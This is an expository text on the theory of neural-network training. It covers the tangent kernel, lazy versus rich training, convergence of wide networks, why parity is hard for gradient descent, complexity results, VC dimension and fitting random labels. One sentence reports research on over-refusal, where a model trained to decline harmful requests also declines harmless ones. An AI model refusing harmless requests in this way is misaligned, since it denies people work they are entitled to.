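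Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested whether the query and key matrices need to be learned. In one variant they froze both matrices at their random starting values, but the attention weights still depended on the text. In another they fixed the attention weights at random values, regardless of the text. In a retrieval task, the model received a list of up to 30 pairs and had to give the partner of one item.

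| Task | Standard transformer | Frozen query and key matrices | Fixed attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (accuracy) | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers (accuracy) | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (loss, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

Retrieval depended much more on attention varying with the text than on the query and key matrices being learned. Freezing these matrices does not freeze the attention pattern completely, because training still changes the representations they multiply. Addition needed neither text-dependent attention nor learned query and key matrices, because the digits are paired the same way in every sum. The variant with fixed attention weights also encoded token positions differently, so the attention weights may not account for the whole difference.

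### How a step on one example changes other outputs

Two inputs that activate the same unit share its parameters, so a step on one can also change the output for the other. Let ℓ′ be the slope of the loss with respect to the output on the training example (x, y), which for the squared loss is 2(f(x; θ) − y). A gradient step of size η on this example changes the parameters by

Δθ = −η ℓ′ ∇f(x; θ),

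where the gradient is with respect to θ. For a small step, the output at any other input x′ changes by approximately ∇f(x′; θ)·Δθ. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

Δf(x′) ≈ −η ℓ′ K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

K is the tangent kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it to describe how training changes the whole function a network computes. K is symmetric, so at a given θ, a step on x affects x′ as strongly as a same-sized correction on x′ would affect x. The approximation leaves out terms of order η², so it describes one small step and must be recalculated as θ changes.

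For the one-hidden-layer network, multiplying the gradients gives

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)φ(zⱼ′) + Σⱼ aⱼ²φ′(zⱼ)φ′(zⱼ′)(x·x′ + 1),

where zⱼ′ is unit j's total on x′. The first sum comes from the output weights and the second from the hidden weights and biases. With ReLU units, only those that are on for both inputs contribute.

For example, if the exclusive-or network starts with the two features from the solution but with both output weights set to 0, its output is 0 everywhere. One step of size 0.1 on the example (1, 0), whose answer is 1, raises a₁ to 0.2, because the slope for a₁ is −2. The second feature is 0 on this example, so a₂ does not change. The hidden parameters do not change either, because their slopes contain a factor of aⱼ, which is 0 before the step.

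| Input | Correct answer | K with (1, 0) | Output after the step | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | the example used in the step |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | helpful |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | harmful |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Training on an example can therefore improve the output on an unseen input, make it worse or leave it unchanged. The formula contains the correct answer at x but not the one at x′, so it does not ensure that the change at x′ is an improvement. If (1, 1) is in the training set, later steps on it will correct the output there. If training instead uses only the other three inputs and changes only the output weights, it ends with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0. These weights fit all three inputs exactly but give 2 at (1, 1), where the correct answer is 0.

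With many training examples, a full gradient step changes the output at x′ by −(η/n) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ K(xᵢ, x′), where ℓ′ᵢ is the slope for example i. Each training example raises or lowers the output at x′ by an amount that depends on K. For the filing cabinet described earlier, K is zero between any two different inputs, so training never changes the output at a new input. K also controls how quickly the errors on the training inputs shrink.

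To study language models, researchers add a factor to this formula that converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, treats K as a measure of similarity between examples and studies how the effects of many updates accumulate. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, in which a model trained to decline harmful requests also declines harmless ones. The paper analyses only the first token of the reply, because each later token also depends on the tokens before it.

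### When the features barely move

If K stayed the same throughout training, a network would behave like a much simpler model. Simon and colleagues describe this model, the linearised network, which replaces f with its first-order approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The linearised network is linear in θ, though usually not in x. It has one fixed feature for each parameter, the slope of the output with respect to that parameter at the start of training. Theorists call training "lazy" when the real network stays close to this approximation, and "rich" when its features change substantially.

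Very wide networks can be lazy because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a network has N hidden units and divides the sum of their contributions by √N. To change the output by about 1, each unit's contribution has to change by only about 1/√N, if all the changes push the output in the same direction. With 10,000 units, that is 0.01. As N grows, the individual changes become negligible and K stays constant. Jacot and colleagues proved this for deep networks too, and showed that in the limit of infinite width K depends only on the network's depth, the function φ and the spread of the starting parameters. How a correction on one input affects the output on another is then fixed before training begins, whatever the data.

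Dividing by N instead of √N leads to a different limit. Each unit's contribution must change by about 1 for the output to change by 1, so the features change however wide the network is, and width alone does not make training lazy. The essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* describes how later work extended this limit from two-layer networks to deeper ones.

In networks of ordinary size, the scale of the output can have the same effect. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the hidden weights grew and clustered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, but the loss still fell because tiny changes in the weights were enough to change the output. According to *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through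 the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026), the size of the starting weights and the step size also matter. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between lazy and rich training, where a network's position depends on the relative and absolute sizes of the starting weights in different layers.

In the lazy regime, the lower layers learn as well as the last one. Jacot and colleagues point out that the infinite-width kernel includes a term for the lower layers, whose changes are individually tiny but collectively significant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that, with a suitable definition, even features evolve in this regime. They do not evolve under the more common definition, which requires the hidden units' responses to a given input to change noticeably.

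Recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model is often close to lazy. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but kept a stable directional structure, which suggests that the model mostly amplified features it already had. It also shows that the starting kernel can still describe such training accurately if the time scale is adjusted. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's related finding that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses fine-tuning using the model linearised around its pretrained parameters. These results do not imply that pretraining is lazy, because fine-tuning starts with features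 that pretraining has already produced.

A network trained from scratch can also switch regimes during training. In the modular-addition experiment described earlier, a transformer fitted its training pairs long before it could add new ones. Several researchers interpret this delay as a late switch from lazy to rich training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) analyses the switch in a two-layer network. At first, the output weights memorise the examples using hidden features that have hardly changed. Later, the gradient reaching the hidden weights develops a component that matches the structure of the task, and the features begin to change in a coordinated way. If this is right, the network could fit the training pairs with nearly unchanged features but had to learn new ones to add unseen pairs.

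### What learned features gain

Learning features changes K, which determines which inputs share corrections. Suppose the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the answer depends only on the first coordinate. A ReLU unit with weights (1, 1) and no bias outputs 2 for the first input and 0 for the second. Training its output weight on one input therefore doesn't change the prediction for the other, although both have the same answer. If training changes the unit's weights to (1, 0), it outputs 1 for both inputs, so training its output weight on one changes both predictions equally. But if the answer depended on the second coordinate, the same change in weights would spread corrections between inputs that might need different answers.

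*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) states the general principle that adapting the kernel to the target can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the starting kernel suits the task poorly. Adapting it helps less when the starting kernel already suits the task.

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) measured the gain by subtracting the trained network's test error from that of its fixed kernel. They used two kinds of artificial task, one in which the answer depends on only a few directions in the input and another in which complicated terms build on simpler ones. On both, the networks' error fell orders of magnitude below the kernels' after roughly 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, a network and its kernel improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 examples.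 The gain was also modest in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments on gates, where an infinite-width kernel scored 77.4%, about three points below the ordinary ReLU network.

Researchers disagree about how much these artificial tasks reveal about practical networks. In interviews with Communications of the ACM, the statistician Andrea Montanari said that it is easy to construct tasks on which networks succeed and every kernel method fails. Mikhail Belkin, who studies kernel methods, replied in effect that such examples do not show that real networks compute what these tasks require. Montanari suspects that practical networks succeed through a mixture of feature learning and the linear behaviour that kernels capture.

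Features can change a great deal without being useful. Göring and colleagues trained networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones, which leave no pattern to generalise, and measured how far the kernel moved in each case. For an image network on CIFAR-10, this measure did not distinguish the two cases. On one of the artificial tasks, the kernel moved more for correct labels once there were about 3,000 examples. Rescaling the network's output removed that difference but hardly affected the test error.

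## When gradient descent reaches low training error, and when it stalls

A small enough step against the gradient lowers the training error, but the error can still be far above zero after many steps. Researchers long worried about poor local minima, which are parameter settings where the error is high but no small change lowers it. Gradient descent stops at such a point even if a much better setting exists.

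A single ReLU unit can get stuck in this way. Suppose the model is f(x) = ReLU(wx) and the only training example is x = 1 with the answer 1. If w starts at −1, the unit outputs 0 and the loss is 1. Small changes in w don't change the loss, so gradient descent never reaches the best setting, w = 1. A random starting value of w has a 50% chance of being negative.

If the model sums the outputs of m such units, each with its own random starting weight, any unit that starts with a positive weight can supply the missing output. Training therefore gets stuck only if all m weights start out negative, which has probability 1/2ᵐ, or about one in a thousand for ten units.

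### Why width helps

The same idea extends to many examples. Let rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ be the model's error on example i. The gradient of the training error is then

∇R̂(θ) = (2/n) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ).

This sum is zero if every error is zero. It can also be zero when some errors are not, if the examples' gradients, weighted by the errors, cancel out. They cannot cancel out if the n gradients are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only when every weight is zero. Where the gradients are independent, gradient descent can therefore stop only at zero training error. Each gradient has one number per parameter, so n gradients can be independent only if the model has at least n parameters.

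Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, cite a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the hidden layer has at least as many weights as there are training examples, every local minimum where the loss is differentiable has zero training error. But they note that it is hard to show that gradient descent reaches such a minimum, because the loss is not differentiable everywhere.

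Gradient descent reaches zero training error on a very wide network whether it trains only the output weights, which is a convex problem, or only the hidden weights, which is not. The two resulting networks compute different functions.

### How fast the errors shrink

To find out whether training reaches zero error, we can follow the errors themselves instead of the parameters. Suppose the steps are so small that θ changes continuously, at the rate dθ/dt = −∇R̂(θ). Each error changes as fast as the corresponding output, so the previous section's formula for a full gradient step becomes

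drⱼ/dt = −(2/n) Σᵢ K(xⱼ, xᵢ) rᵢ, or dr/dt = −(2/n) K r,

where r is the list of errors and K is the n-by-n matrix of tangent-kernel values, the inner products of the examples' gradients. The squared length of r then changes at the rate −(4/n) rᵀKr. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ, then rᵀKr is at least λ‖r‖², and so

‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−4λt/n) ‖r(0)‖².

The training error therefore falls to zero exponentially if the smallest eigenvalue of K stays at or above a positive constant λ throughout training, even if K changes.

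For example, consider a model with two weights, f(x) = abx, and one training example, x = 1 with target output 1. The loss (ab − 1)² is not convex, and K is the single number a² + b². At a = b = 0, K is zero and the gradient vanishes, although the loss is 1. This point is a saddle, since the loss falls if a and b move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. But continuous gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts at a = 2 and b = 0 has a² + b² ≥ 4 throughout. It therefore can't approach the saddle, and its loss falls at least as fast as e^(−16t).

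For steps of a definite size, theorists often use a condition named after the mathematicians Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz. If the lowest possible loss is zero, it requires that for some μ > 0

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μL(θ)

at every θ that training passes through. The loss must therefore be steep wherever it is high, which rules out poor local minima, saddles and plateaus along the way. It does not have to be convex. A kernel matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is at least λ satisfies the condition with μ = 2λ/n, because ‖∇R̂‖² = (4/n²) rᵀKr.

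We saw earlier that a step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β), where β limits how fast the gradient changes. Combining this with the condition gives

L(after the step) ≤ (1 − μ/β) L(before the step).

If β = 20 and μ = 1, each step removes at least 5% of the remaining loss, so less than 0.6% is left after 100 steps. Theorists call this a geometric rate, or a linear rate because the logarithm of the loss falls along a straight line.

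### How wide the network must be

The argument needs a kernel whose smallest eigenvalue stays above zero, and Du and colleagues obtain one by making the network wide. They study m ReLU units without biases, with random starting weights, and train only the hidden layer. They scale each input to length 1 and divide the sum of the units' contributions by √m. The proof has three steps:

1. As m grows, the starting kernel approaches a fixed matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive if no two training inputs are parallel.
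2. The kernel changes only when units switch on or off for some training input. If no unit's weights move further than about λ₀/n², few units switch, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.
3. Each unit contributes only 1/√m of its output, so its weights move slowly. While the errors shrink exponentially, no unit's weights can move further in total than 2√n‖r(0)‖/(λ₀√m).

The vector of starting errors has length about √n, so the distance in step 3 is about n/(λ₀√m). For this to be less than λ₀/n², the width m must exceed roughly n⁶/λ₀⁴. The full theorem also has a factor that depends on the permitted probability of failure.

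No two inputs can be parallel, because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output. Such a network can't fit unrelated answers at x and 2x. *Convergence rates for gradient descent* (2021) proves that, for any piecewise linear activation function that is not a straight line, the limiting kernel has only positive eigenvalues as long as the inputs are distinct. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the kernel argument to deep networks.

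These widths are far larger than any used in practice. Cohen and colleagues' network with 200 units in each of two hidden layers learned to classify 5,000 photographs. With n = 5,000, n⁶ alone is about 1.6 × 10²². Du and colleagues used only simple probability bounds and expected better ones to reduce the required width.

In the proof, every unit also stays close to its starting weights, so the proof describes lazy training. Telgarsky remarks that theorists understand gradient descent only very close to the start and very late in training, while practice seems to lie in between. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, in *Deep learning*, conjecture that over-parameterisation lets gradient methods fit the training data in general, but their proof covers networks that behave like linear models. The theorem therefore shows that width can remove the obstacles to fitting, but not that ordinary networks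 fit their data this way.

### The guarantee holds for any labels

The proof barely depends on the training labels. The starting kernel depends on the inputs and the starting weights, and the labels enter only through the starting errors r(0), which must not be too large. If the labels of 1,000 photographs are replaced with coin tosses, the theorem still guarantees zero training error at the same rate. But no model can predict the coin tosses for new photographs, so its expected error there is 50%. A proof that covers this case can't by itself explain why networks trained on real labels do better. Experiments described in the next section confirm that practical networks can fit random labels.

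The target values affect how quickly a network fits them. If K stays constant, we can split the errors into components along its eigenvectors, and the component with eigenvalue λₖ shrinks independently of the others as e^(−2λₖt/n). Training therefore fits the components with large eigenvalues fastest.

Suppose two training inputs each have a K of 1 with themselves and 0.8 with each other, and the network initially outputs 0 for both. The eigenvalues are 1.8, for changes that move both outputs in the same direction, and 0.2, for changes that move them in opposite directions. If both correct answers are 1, the errors fall to 1% of their starting size by time 2.6. If the answers are 1 and −1, this takes until time 23. The network learns to give similar inputs the same answer much faster than it learns to separate them. When the labels are independent coin tosses, they are spread equally, on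 average, across all the eigenvectors, including those with the smallest eigenvalues.

Small eigenvalues can stall training even on a convex problem with a perfect solution. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained a linear model to find the bends in a curve made of straight segments, given its height at 100 evenly spaced points. Training converged very slowly and left clear errors at the bends. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, so the number of steps needed grows with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In this problem, that ratio grows at least as fast as the number of points to the power 3.5.

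A model with only three weights, applied at every position along the curve, did better. Rescaling its inputs to bring the ratio close to 1 made training fast and the model very accurate. A deeper network with more parameters still missed the bends.

### Parity: when the gradient hardly depends on the rule

Some smooth models can represent a rule exactly and still fail to learn it by gradient descent. The standard example is parity. The input is a string of d bits, and the answer is −1 if a secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones and +1 if it contains an even number. The exclusive-or problem is the two-bit case, with different labels. A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of a k-bit subset exactly with k + 1 ReLU units.

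Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is the right one. Let h be the correct parity function, let g(x) = ∇f(x; θ), and take half the squared loss, averaged over all inputs. Its gradient is

E[(f − h)g] = E[fg] − E[hg].

Only the last term depends on h. To see how large it is, consider the parity functions for all 2ᵈ subsets. The product of two different parity functions is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets. This product is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero. The parity functions are therefore perpendicular to one another, like the axes of a 2ᵈ-dimensional space. Each one also has an average square of 1.

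For any one parameter j, E[hgⱼ] is the coordinate of gⱼ along the axis h. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these coordinates add up to E[gⱼ²]. Adding up over all the parameters gives

Σₕ ‖E[hg]‖² = E‖g‖² = G².

This total is spread over the 2ᵈ parities, so the average of ‖E[hg]‖² is G²/2ᵈ. The variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most this average. For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset has a typical size of at most G/32,768.

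In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a sampling error of around G/√B when the model's errors are around 1. For the sampling error to be as small as the informative part, B would have to be about a billion, which is roughly the number of different 30-bit inputs. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid it unless G also grows enormously.

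Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on randomly chosen parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d increased, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

### Flat saddles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute such failures to uninformative gradients rather than to local minima or saddle points. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) agree about local minima but suspect that saddle points matter. They studied tree tensor networks, in which each unit multiplies its inputs together in adjustable combinations and passes the result up a tree. These networks can represent every parity.

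Furman and colleagues proved that such a network has no poor local minima if its weights are the smallest that compute its current function. If the weights start with this property, training with very small steps preserves it. Even without it, any imperfect setting of the weights can reach a lower loss along a path on which the loss never rises. These results hold for every target the network can represent, including parities.

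Training can still reach a point where the downhill path is extremely flat. For example, the two-weight loss (ab − 1)² has a saddle at zero, and moving both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.02. The ten-weight loss (w₁w₂···w₁₀ − 1)² also has a saddle at zero, but moving every weight to 0.1 lowers it by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Furman and colleagues found a similar saddle for the parity of all the input bits, at a setting where the network's output favours neither answer. For 32 bits, moving a small distance from this saddle can lower the loss by at most a constant times that distance to the power 17, so halving the distance reduces the limit by a factor of about 131,000. They proved that this saddle exists, but not that ordinary training runs stall there. The two explanations overlap, because the gradient near such a flat saddle is tiny and gives little indication of which way to move.

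### Starting weights and batch size

The variance bound is an average over all subsets, so it doesn't show that any particular parity is hard. A network's starting point could favour one of them. The parity of all d bits is a natural test because there is no subset to find, but standard networks fail to learn it too.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains this failure for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and initial weights drawn from a normal distribution. The analysis covers gradient descent with slight random noise added to each step and a loss that falls as the network's output becomes more correlated with the correct answer. For any fixed parity, the number of steps needed for meaningful progress grows exponentially with the size of the subset of input bits that defines it.

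The reason is that a unit with random weights switches on and off almost independently of the parity. For 101 bits, its correlation with the parity is typically below 0.00001, compared with about 0.04 for a unit with equal weights on all 101 bits. The theorem's constants are loose, so with starting weights of typical size 1 it covers only parities of more than 500 bits, although training fails in experiments at far smaller sizes.

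In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) showed that a different random start makes the parity of all the bits easy to learn. They set each hidden weight to +1 or −1 at random and coded the bits as +1 or −1. A unit's total, before its bias, is then d minus twice the number of positions where the input and the weight have opposite signs. Whether that number is even or odd depends only on the parity of the input and the unit's fixed weights, so the total determines the input's parity.

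With on the order of d⁴ hidden units, a single gradient step on the output weights gives perfect accuracy. The network still learns when noise of size up to about 1/d is added to the starting weights. But when the starting weights are drawn entirely from a Gaussian distribution, accuracy stays at chance for any number of steps polynomial in d. Both cases have the same architecture, loss and target, so smoothness can't explain the difference.

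Batch size also matters. Averaging the gradient over many inputs removes most of the information about the subset, but the gradient on a single example carries the full effect of that example's label. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent with small enough batches can learn any parity in polynomial time. The starting weights must be carefully constructed, but they do not depend on the subset. Shoshani and Shamir describe the construction as contrived, because it makes the network carry out a general-purpose algorithm. The result still disproves the unqualified claim that gradient descent can't learn parity.

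Parities of small subsets are easier to learn. According to Abbe and colleagues, standard networks can learn the parity of k out of d bits from roughly dᵏ⁻¹ examples, which is about 6 million for 5 bits out of 50. The order of the examples can also help. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), a four-layer network learned a parity of this size from a random walk, in which each input differs slightly from the previous one. If two inputs differ in a single bit and have different answers, that bit must belong to the subset.

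### Supplying the intermediate answers

Parity also becomes learnable if the training data include intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. When they trained it only on the final answer, the network succeeded for k = 1 and 2 but failed completely for k = 3, even after 20,000 steps. When the training also included the slope of each line, it learned the task within 2,500 steps.

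Kim and Suzuki (2024) did the same for a simplified one-layer transformer in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. They divided the parity of k bits into a tree of two-bit parities and trained the model to produce each intermediate result in turn. If the model receives the correct earlier results during training and has somewhat more than d² examples, it can learn the whole task in one gradient step. Each two-bit parity depends on only two earlier values, so the informative part of the gradient is of order 1/d², whereas for a large hidden subset it would be exponentially small.

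They tested this on a subset of 32 bits out of 64, with 100,000 examples:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | stuck at the loss of a model that always outputs 0 |
| Intermediate results, with the model building on its own earlier outputs | some intermediate results improved, but the final answer did not |
| Intermediate results, with the correct earlier results supplied | solved |
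| Intermediate results, with a filter that blocks later steps until earlier ones work | solved |

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable bound for learning the parity of all the input bits with intermediate steps, and a much less favourable one without them. This is consistent with the variance bound because the intermediate steps change the task. They reveal which bits belong together, and whoever writes them must already know the subset.

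### Fitting a sample of parity without learning the rule

Failing to learn parity is different from failing to fit examples of it. Each example gives one equation about which positions belong to the subset, and 40 random examples determine the subset with more than 99.9% probability when d = 30. With three positions, for instance, suppose 110, 011 and 100 all have odd parity over the subset. Then 100 shows that position 1 is in the subset, 110 rules out position 2, and 011 shows that position 3 is in the subset. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can find the subset from enough examples for any number of bits.

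A sufficiently wide network can also reach a training error of 0 on those 40 examples, since the convergence theorem holds for any labels. But if the network is lazy and starts with an output of 0, its final output is a weighted sum of 40 functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, x₄₀), which do not depend on the subset. Averaged over all the parities, such a sum can capture at most 40/2³⁰ of a parity's average square, by the same use of Pythagoras's theorem as before. The network's expected squared error is therefore at least 0.99999996 on average, compared with 1 for always answering 0.

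Kim and Suzuki's transformer, by contrast, had at most 9,025 adjustable weights for 100,000 examples. These were too few to memorise the answers, so when the transformer failed to learn the rule, it also failed to fit the training data.

### Which hardness results depend on unproved assumptions

The variance bound and Shoshani and Shamir's theorem don't rely on unproved assumptions. Neither does Michael Kearns's proof from the 1990s that algorithms can't learn parities efficiently if they see only approximate averages over the data, never individual examples. Furman and colleagues apply this result to gradient descent on the full data distribution. All of these results apply only to restricted classes of algorithms, which don't include Gaussian elimination.

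Other results cover every training algorithm but assume that P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved belief that some problems cannot be solved efficiently even though their solutions are easy to check. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) shows that finding weights for a single ReLU unit that even approximately minimise the squared error on a training set is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

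*Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, 2018) proves that training a network with two hidden layers is NP-hard, but gives an efficient algorithm for the case where the input dimension is fixed. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that training is still NP-hard with a fixed input dimension if the hidden layer can grow. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) goes further and proves that training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

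These results concern the hardest possible datasets for networks of limited size. They are compatible with the convergence theorem because it applies to networks with far more units than the data require, which makes fitting easy.

Some more precise estimates relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential.

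In *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2022) had used the hypothesis to argue that brute-force training methods are close to optimal as the number of inputs grows. That argument is no longer supported, although its conclusion may still be true. The NP-hardness results still stand, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential without being efficient.

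Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm solves noisy parity, where some of the answers are wrong. P ≠ NP would not be enough to prove this. Gaussian elimination fails because, if 10% of the answers are wrong, the chance that 500 equations are all correct is about 10⁻²³. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not refute the assumption, since theorists already knew of algorithms for noisy parity that are faster than exponential but not efficient. The results on noise-free parity do not depend on this assumption.

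All the NP-hardness results are about reaching low training error. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) points out that none of the complexity papers on training addresses overfitting, which becomes a problem only after training has succeeded.

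## Why a good fit does not settle what happens on new inputs

Suppose a model takes a four-bit string, such as 0110, as input and has one parameter for each of the 16 possible strings. Its output is the parameter for the input string. Every correct answer is +1 or −1, all the parameters start at 0, and 12 of the 16 strings appear in the training set. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on those 12.

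The slope of this loss with respect to a seen string's parameter is θ − y, the current error on that string. A gradient step of size 0.5 therefore halves the error, and after ten steps each error falls from 1 to below 0.001. The parameters of the four unseen strings do not affect the loss, so the slopes with respect to them are zero and these parameters stay at 0 however long training continues.

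This lookup table can represent any function of four bits. Its loss is smooth and convex, and gradient descent quickly brings it close to zero. But the table is no better on unseen strings after training than before. Only a quarter of the four-bit strings are unseen here, but a million training strings would cover less than 0.1% of all 30-bit strings.

As with the filing cabinet, the tangent kernel K(x, x′) is zero whenever x and x′ differ, so correcting the output for one string never changes the output for another.

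Like the filing cabinet, the table has fixed features, so it does not satisfy line 2 of the argument. Even with adjustable features, the table would not generalise. Each string can have two parameters, a feature b and a weight a, with output ab. If every a starts at 1 and every b at 0, gradient descent with small steps still fits all the seen strings and changes their features along the way, so both premises of the argument now hold. But different strings still share no parameters, so K is still zero between them and the outputs for unseen strings stay at 0.

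A model can therefore generalise only if different inputs share parameters. Sharing parameters does not guarantee generalisation, because a training step that corrects one output can make another worse, as the exclusive-or example showed.

### One parameter can fit any labels

The lookup table has more parameters than training examples, so one might expect a model with very few parameters to have to learn a rule. The classifier sign(sin(θx)) is a counterexample. It has one parameter, and sin(θx) is smooth in both θ and x. Suppose the training points are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with labels +, − and +. Then θ = 101π fits all three:

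| x | Label | θx | sin(θx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | + | 10.1π | 0.309 |
| 0.01 | − | 1.01π | −0.031 |
| 0.001 | + | 0.101π | 0.312 |

The same recipe works for any labels on the points 10⁻¹, 10⁻², ..., 10⁻ⁿ, as the worked solution *Ex. 7.8* proves. It starts with θ = π and adds 10ⁱπ for every i whose point 10⁻ⁱ has the label −. At the point 10⁻ʲ, the terms with i greater than j add multiples of 10π to θx, which are whole turns and do not change the sine. The term with i = j, present only if the label is −, adds π and reverses the sign. Everything else adds up to a positive amount less than 0.12π, so the sine is negative if the label is − and positive otherwise.

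The example shows that neither smoothness nor a small number of parameters limits the labels a model can fit. Gradient descent would still have trouble finding such a θ, because the training error goes up and down many times as θ increases.

Theorists measure this ability with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The class sign(wx + b) has two parameters and a VC dimension of 2, since it cannot give three points on a line the labels +, −, +. The sine class has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. A University of Washington (2026) course uses the sine class as an example of how a class with few parameters can be very complex and even impossible to learn.

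However, a method with infinite VC dimension can still perform well. *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* offers the nearest-neighbour method as another example. This method gives each new input the label of the closest training example, and it works well on many practical problems.

### What a capacity bound guarantees

Capacity matters in theory because training error is a more reliable estimate of the expected error when the choice of functions is limited. If a single function is chosen before anyone sees the data, its error rate on n random examples is an average of n independent outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average differs from the expected error by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

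This does not apply directly to a trained model, because training uses the examples to choose the function. The standard solution is to cover every function that training might choose. If there are M of them, the probability that at least one is off by ε or more is at most M times as large. Setting that probability to δ and solving for ε gives

|R − R̂| ≤ √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

for all M functions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorists call a guarantee of this kind uniform convergence. For infinite classes, the VC dimension takes over the role of ln M.

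With 50,000 examples, a million functions and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can compute up to 2^(32,000,000) functions, which raises the bound to about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for this network, as it is for any such network with more than about 4,500 parameters.

An empty bound does not guarantee that the network generalises well, but it does not imply that the network generalises badly either. In the mid-2010s many theorists hoped to get useful bounds by showing that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can represent.

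### Networks fit random labels

In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), an update of their 2016 paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of training photographs with random ones, so that a photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained standard networks on these photographs, using the same architectures and training settings as for the correct labels.

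Networks of several designs reached zero training error on randomly labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Their test error was 90%, the same as for random guessing. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs and 1,000 classes, a network gave the assigned random label for 95.20% of the training photographs, although nobody had tuned the settings for this task. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay by the blogger LawrenceC, training on random CIFAR-10 labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on the real ones.

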